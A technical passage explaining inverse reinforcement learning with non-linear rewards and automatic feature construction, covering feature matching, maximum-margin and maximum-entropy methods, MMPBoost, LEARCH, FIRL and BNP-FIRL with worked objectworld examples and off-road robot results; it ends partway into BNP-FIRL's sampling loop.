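# Inverse reinforcement learning with non-linear rewards and automatically constructed features

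## Inverse reinforcement learning and the linear reward assumption

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which scores every situation, and an algorithm searches for the behavior that earns the highest total. In IRL, someone who is good at a task (the "expert") demonstrates it, and an algorithm searches for a reward function that explains the demonstration. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) takes its definition of IRL from Stuart Russell, who in 1998 listed the inputs as measurements of an agent's behavior in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of its physical environment, including its body.

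Driving is the usual example of a task that many people can do but few could write a reward function for. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list some of what a driver trades off: a safe following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. They wrote that they could drive but could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write a reward by hand for a much smaller task, merging onto a crowded freeway. It gives +1 for an action that brings the speeds of the merging car and its neighbor closer together and −1 for one that moves them further apart. This reward covers speed matching but omits the gaps to the cars in front and behind, each of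 which would need another term and more tuning.

Inferring a driver's reward is more useful than copying the driver's actions when a robot faces a situation the driver never demonstrated. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly and has a few example routes to learn from. If the robot copies the expert's actions, it learns to turn right at a particular intersection but has no basis for choosing a turn at an intersection the expert never visited. If it instead infers a preference for roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration.

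### Features and the linear reward

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. A state s describes the situation at one moment, such as which lane the car is in and where the other cars are. An action is one of the moves open to the agent, such as steering into the left lane, and transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. A policy π is a rule that picks an action (or odds over actions) in every state. The reward function R attaches a number to each state, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later, so that a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value. The value of a policy is the discounted total it can expect to collect:

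V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ) ], with the states sₜ generated by following π.

An IRL algorithm is typically given all of this except R, plus demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions.

Left unrestricted, R is a table with one free number per state, and a handful of demonstrations touches only a sliver of the table. Early methods therefore put a strong restriction on it. A person first chooses features, functions that each turn a state into a number, and the algorithm then assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

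R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

Only the k weights remain to be learned. Abbeel and Ng's highway simulator had fifteen features. Five indicated the car's position across the road (three lanes and an off-road strip on either side), and ten indicated the distance to the closest car in the same lane, in steps of one car length. A weight then sets how much reward the driver gains or loses for each moment in the right lane, or for each collision.

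Linearity buys something quite specific. Put the weighted sum into the formula for value, and the weights, which do not change from step to step, come out in front:

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ) ] = w · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w · μ(π).

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature. However complicated the policy, these k numbers settle its value under every linear reward there is. Suppose a learner finds a policy π whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μ(E). The gap in value between the two, measured with the expert's true and unknown weights w*, is

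|w* · μ(π) − w* · μ(E)| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(E)‖ ≤ ε,

provided the true weights have length at most 1, which is only a choice of scale. The learner never needed w*. It can have the weights quite wrong and still perform as well as the expert, to within ε, because matching the feature expectations matches the performance.

In the simulator, one of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and Abbeel and Ng ran their algorithm on each recording. The "nice" driver avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, spending 59.8% of the time there, compared with 60.4% for the learned policy. The learned reward weights also looked sensible, with −0.077 for a collision and +0.032 for the right lane, about four times the weight of either other lane. For the "nasty" driver, who hit as many cars as possible, the collision weight was +0.234. Abbeel and Ng noted that their theory doesn't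 guarantee anything about the weights. Because nobody had specified a true reward for any style, they could judge the result only by watching it and comparing feature expectations.

### Choosing among the rewards that fit

The guarantee is useful because demonstrations do not determine the reward. If every weight is zero, all policies are equally good, including the expert's. Doubling every weight leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng and Russell treated this degeneracy, commonly called reward ambiguity, as a key issue in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not identify the reward. Every IRL method therefore needs a further principle for choosing among candidate rewards, and two principles have dominated.

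Maximum-margin learning prefers the reward under which the expert wins by the most. Abbeel and Ng's version keeps a list of policies π₁, π₂, … found so far and solves

maximize t over w with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, subject to w · μ(E) ≥ w · μ(πⱼ) + t for every j.

The number t is the margin by which the expert beats the best rival on the list. The algorithm then computes the optimal policy for the new weights, adds it to the list and solves again. Each round brings in a stronger rival, so the margin shrinks, and the loop stops once t falls to ε or below. At that point, whatever the true weights are, some policy on the list does at least as well as the expert minus ε, and a suitable random mixture of the policies comes within ε of the expert's feature expectations. (Geometrically this is the support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points, with the expert alone on one side.)

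If the expert is imperfect, there may be no weights that make the demonstrated behavior better than the alternatives, and the procedure can then return the useless answer w = 0, t = 0. Gammelli and colleagues present a later variant, maximum margin planning, which can learn informative weights from imperfect driving. It penalizes constraint violations instead of forbidding them, and it requires a wider margin over policies that differ more from the expert's.

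The other principle builds the clumsiness into the model. In 2008 Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a probabilistic expert, for whom the probability of a path τ grows exponentially with its total reward:

P(τ) ∝ exp( w · f(τ) ),

where f(τ) adds up the features along the path. Take two routes whose totals differ by 1. The model's expert takes the better one about 73 percent of the time. With a difference of 5 the figure is over 99 percent, and with a difference of 0.1 the choice is close to a coin toss. So the model tolerates small mistakes and treats large ones as strong evidence. The name comes from the derivation: among all probability distributions over paths that reproduce the expert's average features, this one has the highest entropy, meaning that it assumes the least beyond that match.

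Learning then consists of choosing the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient of the log-probability is the expert's average feature totals minus the model's, so the search stops when the two are equal. The maximum-entropy model therefore leads, in effect, to Abbeel and Ng's matching condition. The formula as written holds when actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are random, the formula is also multiplied by the transition probabilities. This introduces a bias that Osa and colleagues count among the method's main theoretical drawbacks, though a later "causal" version removes it.

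Neither principle requires the reward to be a weighted sum of features. The expert's total reward can exceed every rival's by a margin, and the probability of a path can grow with its total reward, whatever form the reward function takes. Later work could therefore keep both principles and replace the linear reward. With a non-linear reward, however, V(π) = w · μ(π) no longer holds, so matching the expert on the original features no longer guarantees matching its performance, and the optimization problems lose the convexity that made them easy to solve.

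### The problem as Abbeel and Ng left it

Abbeel and Ng end their 2004 paper with two separate problems for future work. One is learning "reward functions that may be non-linear functions of the features", and the other is automatic feature construction and feature selection.

One problem with the linear assumption is that the reward may not be a weighted sum of the features, even when the right features are on the list. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) describes a simulated driver who goes as fast as possible but avoids the two highest of four speeds within a distance of 2 of a police vehicle. Features for speed and for distance to the police are both available. But under a weighted sum, the extra reward for driving at speed 4 rather than speed 2 is the same whether or not the police are nearby, so no choice of weights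 produces a driver who slows down only for the police.

The other concerns the feature list itself. A designer has to think of a feature such as "right lane" before it can have a weight, and if the designer leaves out something the expert cares about, no choice of weights can represent it. An algorithm can build features from rawer material, which is called construction, or pick the few that matter from a long list, which is called selection. Most of the features on such a list may be distractors, which have no bearing on the true reward. Abbeel and Ng showed the benefit of selection in a small experiment. They divided a grid of 128 by 128 cells into 64 blocks, gave each block its own indicator feature, and placed rewards in roughly one block in ten. The algorithm needed fewer demonstrations to approach the expert's performance when it was given the rewarded blocks in advance. This is consistent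 with their proof, in which the sufficient number of demonstrations rises with the number of features.

The two problems are related. Multiplying "fast" by "near the police" creates a new feature, and a reward that was non-linear in the original features becomes linear when that feature is included. Choi and Kim use this approach. The designer supplies atomic features, which are simple indicators of anything that might matter, and the algorithm combines them into composite features. The reward is then again a weighted sum, now over the composites.

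Abbeel and Ng attached two qualifications to their linear assumption. The first is that it excludes no reward if the features are rich enough. When every state-action pair has its own feature, for example, any reward can be written as a weighted sum of features. But this is equivalent to the unrestricted table. A grid of 32 by 32 cells with five actions would need 5,120 weights, and the weight for one cell carries no information about another cell or another grid. Levine, Popović and Koltun point out in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* that a reward fitted this freely is unlikely to show any meaningful structure and would not carry over to new surroundings. The question is therefore whether a short list of features can represent the reward.

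The second qualification is that a slightly wrong feature list does only slight harm. If the true reward is the best weighted sum plus an error, R(s) = w · φ(s) + e(s), then the learned policy falls short of the expert by an amount at most proportional to the largest error in any state. Abbeel and Ng call this graceful degradation, which is accurate when the errors are small. But an error of size e at every step can add up to e/(1 − γ) over a discounted lifetime. It can also raise the expert's return and lower the learner's, so a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations exactly can still fall short by 2e/(1 − γ).

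### A worked example: the objectworld

The standard test bed for non-linear rewards is the objectworld, which Levine and colleagues introduced in 2011. It is a square grid, often 32 by 32, with colored objects scattered at random. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and 30 percent of the time it makes a random move instead. The reward depends on the distance to objects of two particular colors; other colors are distractors. In the original, every object has an inner and an outer color, and only outer colors count. Choi and Kim simplified it to one color per object and fixed the distance thresholds and reward values. In their version, f₁ is 1 if a color-1 object lies less than 3 away from the cell, and f₂ is 1 if a color-2 object lies less than 2 away; otherwise each is 0. The true reward is 1 when both features are 1, −2 when only f₁ is 1, and 0 everywhere else.

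A linear reward w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ cannot represent this. Cells near only color 2 have reward 0, so w₂ = 0, and cells near only color 1 have reward −2, so w₁ = −2. The sum is then −2 for cells near both colors, but their true reward is 1. Adding a constant term b does not help, because cells near neither color have reward 0, so b = 0.

Any fit of the form b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ has an error of at least 0.75 in at least one of the four cases. In such a fit, the value near both colors plus the value near neither equals the sum of the two values near a single color. For the true reward, these sums are 1 + 0 = 1 and −2 + 0 = −2, which differ by 3. The absolute errors in the four cases must therefore total at least 3, an average of at least 0.75 per case. The fit −0.75 − 0.5f₁ + 1.5f₂ reaches this limit, with an error of exactly 0.75 in every case.

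| Cell | f₁ | f₂ | True reward | Best linear fit | True minus fit | −2f₁ + 3f₁f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near both colors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Near color 1 only | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1.25 | −0.75 | −2 |
| Near color 2 only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Near neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best linear fit gets the order of the rewards wrong as well as their sizes. It ranks cells near color 2 alone highest, although their true reward is zero. No other choice of weights gets the order right. If w₁ is positive, a cell near only color 1 ranks above a cell near neither color, although it is the worst place on the grid. If w₁ is zero or negative, a cell near both colors never ranks above one near only color 2, although it is the best.

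Feature matching also fails when a linear reward fits poorly. Suppose that at every step an expert is equally likely to be near both colors or on empty ground, while a learner is equally likely to be near color 1 only or color 2 only. For both of them, f₁ and f₂ each equal 1 half of the time, so their feature expectations are identical. Yet the expert's reward averages 0.5 per step and the learner's averages −1. With γ = 0.99, their discounted totals differ by 150. This is the maximum loss under the second qualification, 2 × 0.75/(1 − 0.99), and half the difference between the best and worst possible totals in such a world.

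Adding the product f₁f₂ as a feature solves the problem. It equals 1 only where both indicators do, so it is their logical "and", and −2f₁ + 3f₁f₂ reproduces the true reward exactly, as the last column of the table shows. However, an algorithm has to find that product itself. Choi and Kim supply one atomic feature for each color and distance threshold. With two colors on a 32 by 32 grid, that makes 64 features and 2,016 possible pairs, not counting triples or negations. Adding more thresholds can't replace the product. A weighted sum of thresholds can represent any function of the distance to each color (as Abbeel and Ng's ten distance features did for the nearest car), but it can only add those functions together, so it can't represent how the colors interact.

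### Scoring a learned reward

Reward ambiguity makes it hard to judge a learned reward, and Arora and Doshi settle on comparing the values of the learned and true policies. They consider it misleading to compare the rewards directly, because rescaling a reward changes all its numbers without changing the behavior, while two rewards that agree almost everywhere may produce very different behavior. Counting the states in which the two policies choose different actions is not much better, because one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task.

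The usual measure of this type is the expected value difference. Take the learned reward, compute the policy that is optimal for it, and let that policy loose in the environment while scoring it with the true reward. Then subtract its total from the total of the truly optimal policy:

expected value difference = V(policy optimal for the true reward) − V(policy optimal for the learned reward), both under the true reward.

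Choi and Kim average the difference over all starting states. An average of zero means that an agent acting on the learned reward loses no true reward. An agent that could have stayed in a cell worth 1 and instead stays in a cell worth 0 loses 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. Computing this measure requires knowing the true reward, so it can be used in simulated worlds such as the objectworld but not for the five driving styles.

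A low expected value difference in the training environment does not guarantee that the learned reward will work elsewhere. For example, if every color-2 object on the training grid is right beside a color-1 object, no cell is near color 2 only, so the case in the third row of the table never occurs. The weighted sum −2f₁ + 3f₂ then fits every cell perfectly, and the expected value difference is zero. But if the objects are rearranged so that a color-2 object stands alone, the same reward assigns 3 to the cells around it and only 1 to the cells that are actually best, so the agent heads for the wrong place.

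The transfer test is meant to catch this. It evaluates the learned reward in new environments generated by the same rules but with different layouts. Levine and colleagues scored each learned reward on its training grid and on four other random grids, and Choi and Kim used ten other grids for each training grid. A method that relies on the wrong features may do well on the training grid but should do poorly on the new ones.

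## Adding non-linear features by boosting

Boosting builds a complicated function by adding up many simple ones, each trained to correct the errors of the sum so far. Osa and colleagues describe it as the earliest approach to learning highly non-linear rewards. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed this approach from 2006 onward, mainly for robots that drive off-road.

These robots plan on a map divided into cells. Each cell has features such as elevation, slope and vegetation, and a cost function turns them into a single number. Cost is negative reward, so the planner looks for the path with the lowest total cost from start to goal. Engineers usually wrote the cost function by hand and adjusted it until the robot drove sensibly.

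### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, learned the cost function from example paths instead. For a demonstrated path D and any other path P between the same two points, they required

cost(D) ≤ cost(P) − loss(P),

where loss(P) measures how much P differs from D. The simplest loss counts the cells on P that D does not visit. A path that strays from the demonstration for 3 cells must then cost at least 3 more than the demonstration, and one that strays for 50 cells must cost at least 50 more. With a fixed margin, a near-copy of the demonstration would have to lose by as much as a disastrous detour.

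A map has far too many paths to check one by one. But if the condition holds for the path with the smallest cost(P) − loss(P), it holds for all of them, and an ordinary planner can find that path once the algorithm has subtracted the loss from the cost of each cell. This makes the wrong cells artificially cheap during training, so the demonstrated path has to win against a handicap. The shortfall is

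error = cost(D) − min over P of [ cost(P) − loss(P) ],

which is never negative, because D is itself one of the paths and has a loss of 0. Training minimizes the average error plus a penalty on large weights. (Without the penalty, multiplying all the weights by a large number would turn any tiny advantage into a sufficient margin.) When the cost is a weighted sum of features, each update compares feature totals. If the planned path crosses more vegetation than the demonstrated one, the weight on vegetation goes up.

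In an early test on satellite images, the planner learned to follow roads when trained on a single example path, and to hide among trees when trained on a different one. Both preferences carried over to a part of the map not used in training. For comparison, Ratliff and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the expert's next move directly. It was right 70 to 85 percent of the time, but it produced poor paths.

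### MMPBoost, step by step

Maximum margin planning still needed someone to supply features that worked in a weighted sum. Later in 2006, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, introduced MMPBoost, which constructs additional features from the ones supplied. It repeats five steps:

1. Fit the weights on the current features by maximum margin planning.
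2. Subtract the loss from the resulting costs and plan the cheapest path.
3. Label each cell on the planned path +1 and each cell on the demonstrated path −1.
4. Train a simple classifier, such as a small decision tree, to predict the label from a cell's original features.
5. Apply the classifier to every cell of every map, and add its output to the list of features.

The objectworld shows how this can find what a linear fit misses. The expert and the learner from that example have identical feature totals, which gives a linear method nothing to correct. Their labels, however, differ completely. The learner's cells, near exactly one color, get +1, and the expert's, near both or neither, get −1. A tree that splits on f₁ and then on f₂ separates the two groups perfectly. If h is the tree's output, then

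R = −0.75 − 0.5f₁ + 1.5f₂ − 0.75h

is exactly the true reward. The first three terms are the best linear fit from the earlier table, and the tree supplies the remaining 0.75 in each case. One practical catch is that most tree-growing programs choose one split at a time. In a perfectly balanced case like this one, the first split achieves nothing by itself, and such a program may stop there.

### Why this is gradient descent in a space of functions

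Ordinary gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Functional gradient descent does the same with the cost function itself as the unknown. Suppose the cost c(v) could take any value for each possible list of features v, independently of all the others. Let n_D(v) be the number of cells with features v on the demonstrated path, and n_P(v) the number on the planned path. Then

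error = Σ n_D(v) c(v) − Σ n_P(v) c(v) + loss(P).

A tiny change to c(v) does not change which path is cheapest, except when there is a tie. The derivative of the error with respect to c(v) is therefore n_D(v) − n_P(v), and the steepest way down is to change c(v) in proportion to

g(v) = n_P(v) − n_D(v).

The cost should rise for terrain that the planned path crosses more often than the demonstrated path does, and fall for terrain that it crosses less often. Where both paths cross the same kind of terrain equally often, their contributions cancel.

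Taken literally, this step would change the cost only for the exact feature values that occur on the two paths. The rest of the map would learn nothing from it. Boosting therefore looks for the simple function h that points most nearly in the same direction, meaning the one with the largest Σ g(v) h(v). If h is always +1 or −1, this sum equals

Σ |g(v)| − 2 × (total |g(v)| of the cells that h misclassifies),

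where the correct label for v is the sign of g(v). The best direction is thus the classifier with the smallest weighted error, and finding it is the job of step 4. Plain functional gradient descent would now add a small multiple of h to the cost. MMPBoost adds h to the feature list and refits all the weights.

### LEARCH and positive costs

Off-road robots commonly plan with A\*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, or a variant of it, and these algorithms need every cost to be positive. If a loop of cells had a negative total cost, the robot could keep lowering the cost of its path by driving around the loop, and no cheapest path would exist. A\* also relies on an estimate of the remaining cost that never exceeds the true cost, and strictly positive costs ensure that a useful one exists.

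Adding trees to a cost function can easily push it below zero. MMPBoost prevents this by solving a constrained linear problem inside every round, which made it awkward to implement and slow to converge. In 2009 Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search*, presented a simpler alternative called LEARCH, which adds each new function to the logarithm of the cost:

log c ← log c + αh, or equivalently c ← c · exp(αh),

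where α is the step size. Suppose two kinds of terrain start with a cost of 1, and ten rounds with α = 0.5 raise one and lower the other. Adding directly to the cost would give 6 and −4. LEARCH gives about 148 and 0.007. Both are positive, and the much wider range is useful when some terrain is worth a very long detour. The update still points downhill, because wherever the gradient step would raise the cost, multiplying by the exponential raises it too. That argument assumes the exact gradient, though, and a small tree only approximates it.

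### What the robots did

The first MMPBoost experiment used only a grayscale aerial image, five blurred copies of it and a constant as inputs. A person drew example paths in one region, and Ratliff and colleagues tested the learned costs in another. Linear maximum margin planning produced a nearly uniform cost map, and its paths ran almost straight to the goal. MMPBoost, using trees with ten leaves, matched the person's routes well, and the first feature it added mainly detected roads. MMPBoost beat the linear method even when the linear method had extra hand-engineered features.

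Part of that gap came from the linear method's narrow range of costs rather than its lack of constructed features. In a similar grayscale test, Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell ran LEARCH with linear functions only, so that the cost was the exponential of a weighted sum. Within six rounds it also matched the expert's behavior well, while the ordinary linear method's paths again headed straight for the goal. Exponentiation alone would not solve the objectworld, because it preserves the weighted sum's ranking of the cells, and no weighted sum of f₁ and f₂ ranks them correctly.

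In the second MMPBoost experiment, an experienced operator drove a large robot by remote control through several kilometers of rough terrain. The drive gave 301 short examples with features from laser scanners and cameras. After a few rounds, the learned costs reproduced the operator's paths better than a cost function that engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests. But MMPBoost started from the engineers' own feature maps, and the comparison appears to use the same 301 examples for training and scoring.

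In the legged-robot experiment, a slow, accurate planner that chose individual footsteps served as the expert instead of a human. MMPBoost used terrain heights to learn a simple cost map that reproduced the resulting body paths. Ratliff and colleagues then used this map to guide the slow planner's search. For the HRP-2, a two-legged robot, this reduced the number of positions searched by an average factor of 123 compared with straight-line guidance and 20 compared with a hand-engineered map. The factor of 123 varied widely, with a standard deviation of 271. At the more aggressive search setting common in practice, the factors were about 11 in both comparisons, and for the four-legged LittleDog they were 2.2 and 3.5.

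The largest trials were on Crusher, a six-wheeled vehicle built for rough terrain. *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) compared three ways of turning aerial data for a 2 km² site into costs. It scored each method from 0 to 1 by how far the resulting paths strayed from new human examples.

| Method | Deviation from human paths |
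|---|---|
| Hand-tuned costs for five terrain classes | 0.56 |
| LEARCH, given the same five classes | 0.52 |
| LEARCH, given the full features | 0.43 |

Automatic tuning accounts for 0.04 of the improvement, and the richer features account for the other 0.09. Drawing the example paths took 12 minutes, while labeling terrain and tuning the costs by hand took an hour. Maps from LEARCH later guided Crusher through more than 600 km of monitored autonomous driving.

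Learning a cost function for Crusher's onboard sensors was harder. Engineers had revised the structure of the existing cost function 145 times over three years, whereas the demonstrations covered about 3 km and took a few hours. Silver and colleagues compared the systems over 295 runs each. The first learned version, trained with the vehicle's long-range planner alone, had twice as many safety stops as the engineered one (0.054 per run against 0.027). A second version was trained with the short-range planner that steered the vehicle, using demonstrations adjusted to what that planner could do. Its rate of 0.030 was statistically indistinguishable from the engineered system's, and the vehicle drove slightly faster.

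These results are strong evidence that the method works as an engineering tool, but weaker evidence about the expert's reward, because the right costs depended on which planner would use them. The true reward was also unknown, so the expected value difference could not be calculated.

*Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2012) extended the approach from terrain to driving styles. Much of this work has since moved to neural networks. *Trailblazer* (Viswanath, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) learns costs from aerial data with a convolutional network. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) still uses a "LEARCH-like procedure" that plans a path and subtracts its visits from the expert's, but it corrects the costs by using the difference to train a neural network. There seems to be little current work on boosted-tree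 rewards, though trees are still used in research on readable rewards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2022 method by Bewley and Lécué that learns one binary tree from preferences.

### Where the method breaks

In each round, MMPBoost and LEARCH compare the demonstration with only one competing path. If five wrong routes score almost equally well, the round corrects only the best-scoring one, and the next plan may switch to another. The maximum-entropy model takes all possible paths into account and tolerates small mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes margin methods as treating the demonstration as a clear "winner", although real demonstrations are noisy.

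Some human paths are not optimal under any cost function the planner can use. Suppose a driver crosses 110 cells of uniform grass when 100 would be enough. Then g = 100 − 110 = −10 for grass, whatever its current cost, so every round lowers the cost of grass. The error would disappear only at a cost of zero, which the planner does not allow, and the falling cost interferes with what the algorithm learned from other examples. Silver and colleagues fixed this by dividing each path's counts by its length, which gives g = 1 − 1 = 0 here. The correction made little difference on simulated demonstrations from an optimal planner but clearly helped on paths drawn by people.

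Replacing the demonstration with the lowest-cost path inside a narrow corridor around it corrects for smaller errors in the demonstrated path. In one example, where the human paths ran too close to some trees, this tripled the learned cost of the trees. The corridor must stay narrow, because a wide one erases the demonstrator's real preferences. Adding the corridor also makes the optimization problem non-convex.

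Distractor features are a more basic problem. MMPBoost adds features and never removes any, and each new tree can use any original feature that happens to differ between the two paths. If the demonstrated roads all lay in shade, for example, a tree could assign a high reward to dark ground. On Crusher, more flexible functions often fitted the training paths better and new paths worse. The best compromise was a mostly linear function with a few small trees, which limits the effect of irrelevant features but does not identify them.

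Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell suggest that LEARCH's multiplicative updates should help because such updates quickly shrink the weights of irrelevant features in linear models. But LEARCH multiplies the cost of each kind of terrain, not the weight of each feature, so the linear result does not apply directly. The Crusher trials did not include known distractors, but a later comparison on a simulated highway did.

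## Building explicit features from simpler ones

That highway comparison comes from *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010), which introduced FIRL. The method builds a reward from logical combinations of atomic features and is designed to leave out irrelevant ones, so the list of atomic features can be long. Given demonstrations, FIRL returns a reward and the features it constructed. The reward can then score any new environment where the atomic features are meaningful.

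### How FIRL works

FIRL alternates between adjusting the reward to fit the demonstrations and finding a compact description of the result. Its current features divide the states into groups, with one reward per group. It starts with a single group containing every state.

The optimization step gives each state its own reward again and solves

minimize over R: Σₛ ( R(s) − R̄(s) )²,

subject to the expert's action being the best one in every demonstrated state. Here R̄(s) is the average of R over the group that contains s. The sum is zero when the reward is constant within each group, so the reward departs from the current features only where the demonstrations force it to.

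Whether an action is best depends on everything that happens afterwards, which looks hard to write as a constraint. The usual trick is to treat the value V(s) of each state as another unknown. For the demonstrated action a, the constraint is

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

and for every other action, V(s) must be at least as large as the same expression. The demonstrated action also has to win by a margin, which rules out a reward of zero everywhere. The objective is a sum of squares and the constraints are linear, so this is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve. Budhraja and Oates (2016), in *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe FIRL as a combination of quadratic programming and regression trees.

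In the fitting step, FIRL fits a regression tree to the reward it has just found. A regression tree predicts a number from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, and here the questions are atomic features. Each state falls into exactly one leaf, which represents the conjunction of the answers that lead to it. FIRL prunes branches that barely improve the fit and uses the remaining leaves as features in the next round.

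In the objectworld, a good tree would first test whether a cell is near color 1. If it is not, the reward is 0. If it is, the tree tests whether the cell is also near color 2, and the reward is 1 if it is and −2 if it is not. These three leaves reproduce the true reward exactly, so there is no reason to add tests for the distractor colors, which would not improve the fit.

MMPBoost's trees can split on an irrelevant feature that happens to differ between two paths. Such a difference has much less influence on FIRL's tree, which has to predict a reward over the entire state space.

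FIRL's weakness is its constraint that the expert's actions must be optimal under the learned reward. If the expert makes a random slip, FIRL must find a reward that makes the slip the best available action. This can add a spurious reward somewhere nearby, and the tree may then split on whatever feature distinguishes that place.

### The highway comparison

Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on a simulated highway with two experts who both liked to drive fast. The "lawful" driver avoided speeding in the right lane, and the "outlaw" driver avoided speeding near police cars. Each rule depends on a combination of features, and the atomic features also included many distractors.

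The table gives three measures for each driver. Misprediction is how often the learned policy chose a different action from the expert, and feature distance is the distance between their feature expectations. Speeds range from 1 to 4.

| Method | Lawful: misprediction | Lawful: feature distance | Lawful: average speed | Outlaw: misprediction | Outlaw: feature distance | Outlaw: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
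| Expert | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| MMPBoost, starting from one speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost, starting from one lane feature | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 | 25.6% | 0.067 | 1.795 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| Linear maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
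| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

Boosting made almost no difference here. With both MMPBoost and the linear method, the car drove a short distance, then slowed to the lowest speed and stayed at it. Levine and colleagues attribute this to the distractors, which had spoiled the linear fit before boosting began.

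In another test, meant to give MMPBoost a form of feature selection, it started with a single feature and its trees could add the others. Starting from a relevant speed feature, it matched the lawful driver's average speed to three decimal places, but it still sometimes sped in the right lane, which the lawful driver avoided. The outlaw version often sped near police cars.

The misprediction rates are not very informative either. FIRL's rate of 22.9% is only about four percentage points better than linear maximum margin planning's, although FIRL's policy drives much like the expert while the linear method's policy crawls. The feature distances, 0.025 for FIRL and 0.111 for the linear method, separate the two policies much better.

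This comparison favors FIRL in that both experts follow the kind of logical rule FIRL can represent. Levine and colleagues also chose MMPBoost's settings themselves, after trying several. The comparison is good evidence that boosting does not select features, but weaker evidence that FIRL reliably finds the right ones. In a later highway test by Choi and Kim, FIRL learned a reward very different from the true one.

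### BNP-FIRL: a probability for every set of features

Choi and Kim's own method, BNP-FIRL (Bayesian nonparametric FIRL), replaces FIRL's alternating search with Bayesian inference. It assigns a prior probability to every possible set of composite features, then updates these probabilities according to how well each set explains the expert's demonstrations. "Nonparametric" means that the number of features has no fixed limit. As in FIRL, the conjunctions may include negated atomic features.

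The likelihood, which measures how well a reward explains the demonstrations, allows for mistakes:

P(a | s) = exp( ηQ\*(s, a) ) / Σ exp( ηQ\*(s, a′) ),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. Q\*(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards. The number η sets how reliable the expert is. With η = 1, an action that loses 2 units of future reward is about 14 percent as likely as the best action. A slip therefore lowers the probability of a reward function but does not rule it out, and a reward that explains one slip at the expense of many sensible actions comes out worse overall.

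The prior is harder to specify. A conjunction can include each atomic feature, include its negation or omit it, so M atomic features allow up to 3ᴹ conjunctions. An objectworld with four colors on a 32 by 32 grid has 128 atomic features and hence about 10⁶¹ conjunctions. Choi and Kim also do not know in advance how many conjunctions the reward needs.

They use the Indian buffet process, a probability distribution over tables of zeros and ones that can have any number of columns. In the standard explanation, customers walk past a buffet with endless dishes. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, α on average. If ζ earlier customers took a dish, customer i takes it with probability ζ/i. Customer i also tries new dishes, α/i on average.

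In BNP-FIRL, the customers are atomic features and the dishes are composite features. If "near color 1" and "near color 2" take the same dish, that dish is the conjunction "near color 1 and near color 2". Later customers add fewer new dishes on average, so the expected total for M customers is only α(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M). For α = 1 and 128 atomic features, this is about 5.4 composite features. The prior thus favors few composite features, but strong enough evidence can add more.

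The buffet alone does not favor short conjunctions. Each customer (an atomic feature) takes α dishes (composites) on average, so in the same example 128 atomic features would share 5.4 composites, with roughly 24 features in each. To shorten the conjunctions and handle distractors, Choi and Kim give each atomic feature a switch that can remove it from every composite, with a prior that favors leaving most switches off. A feature that enters a conjunction is negated with probability 1/2.

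### The sampling loop

The posterior probability of a set of features and weights is proportional to

P(demonstrations | reward) × P(weights) × P(features).

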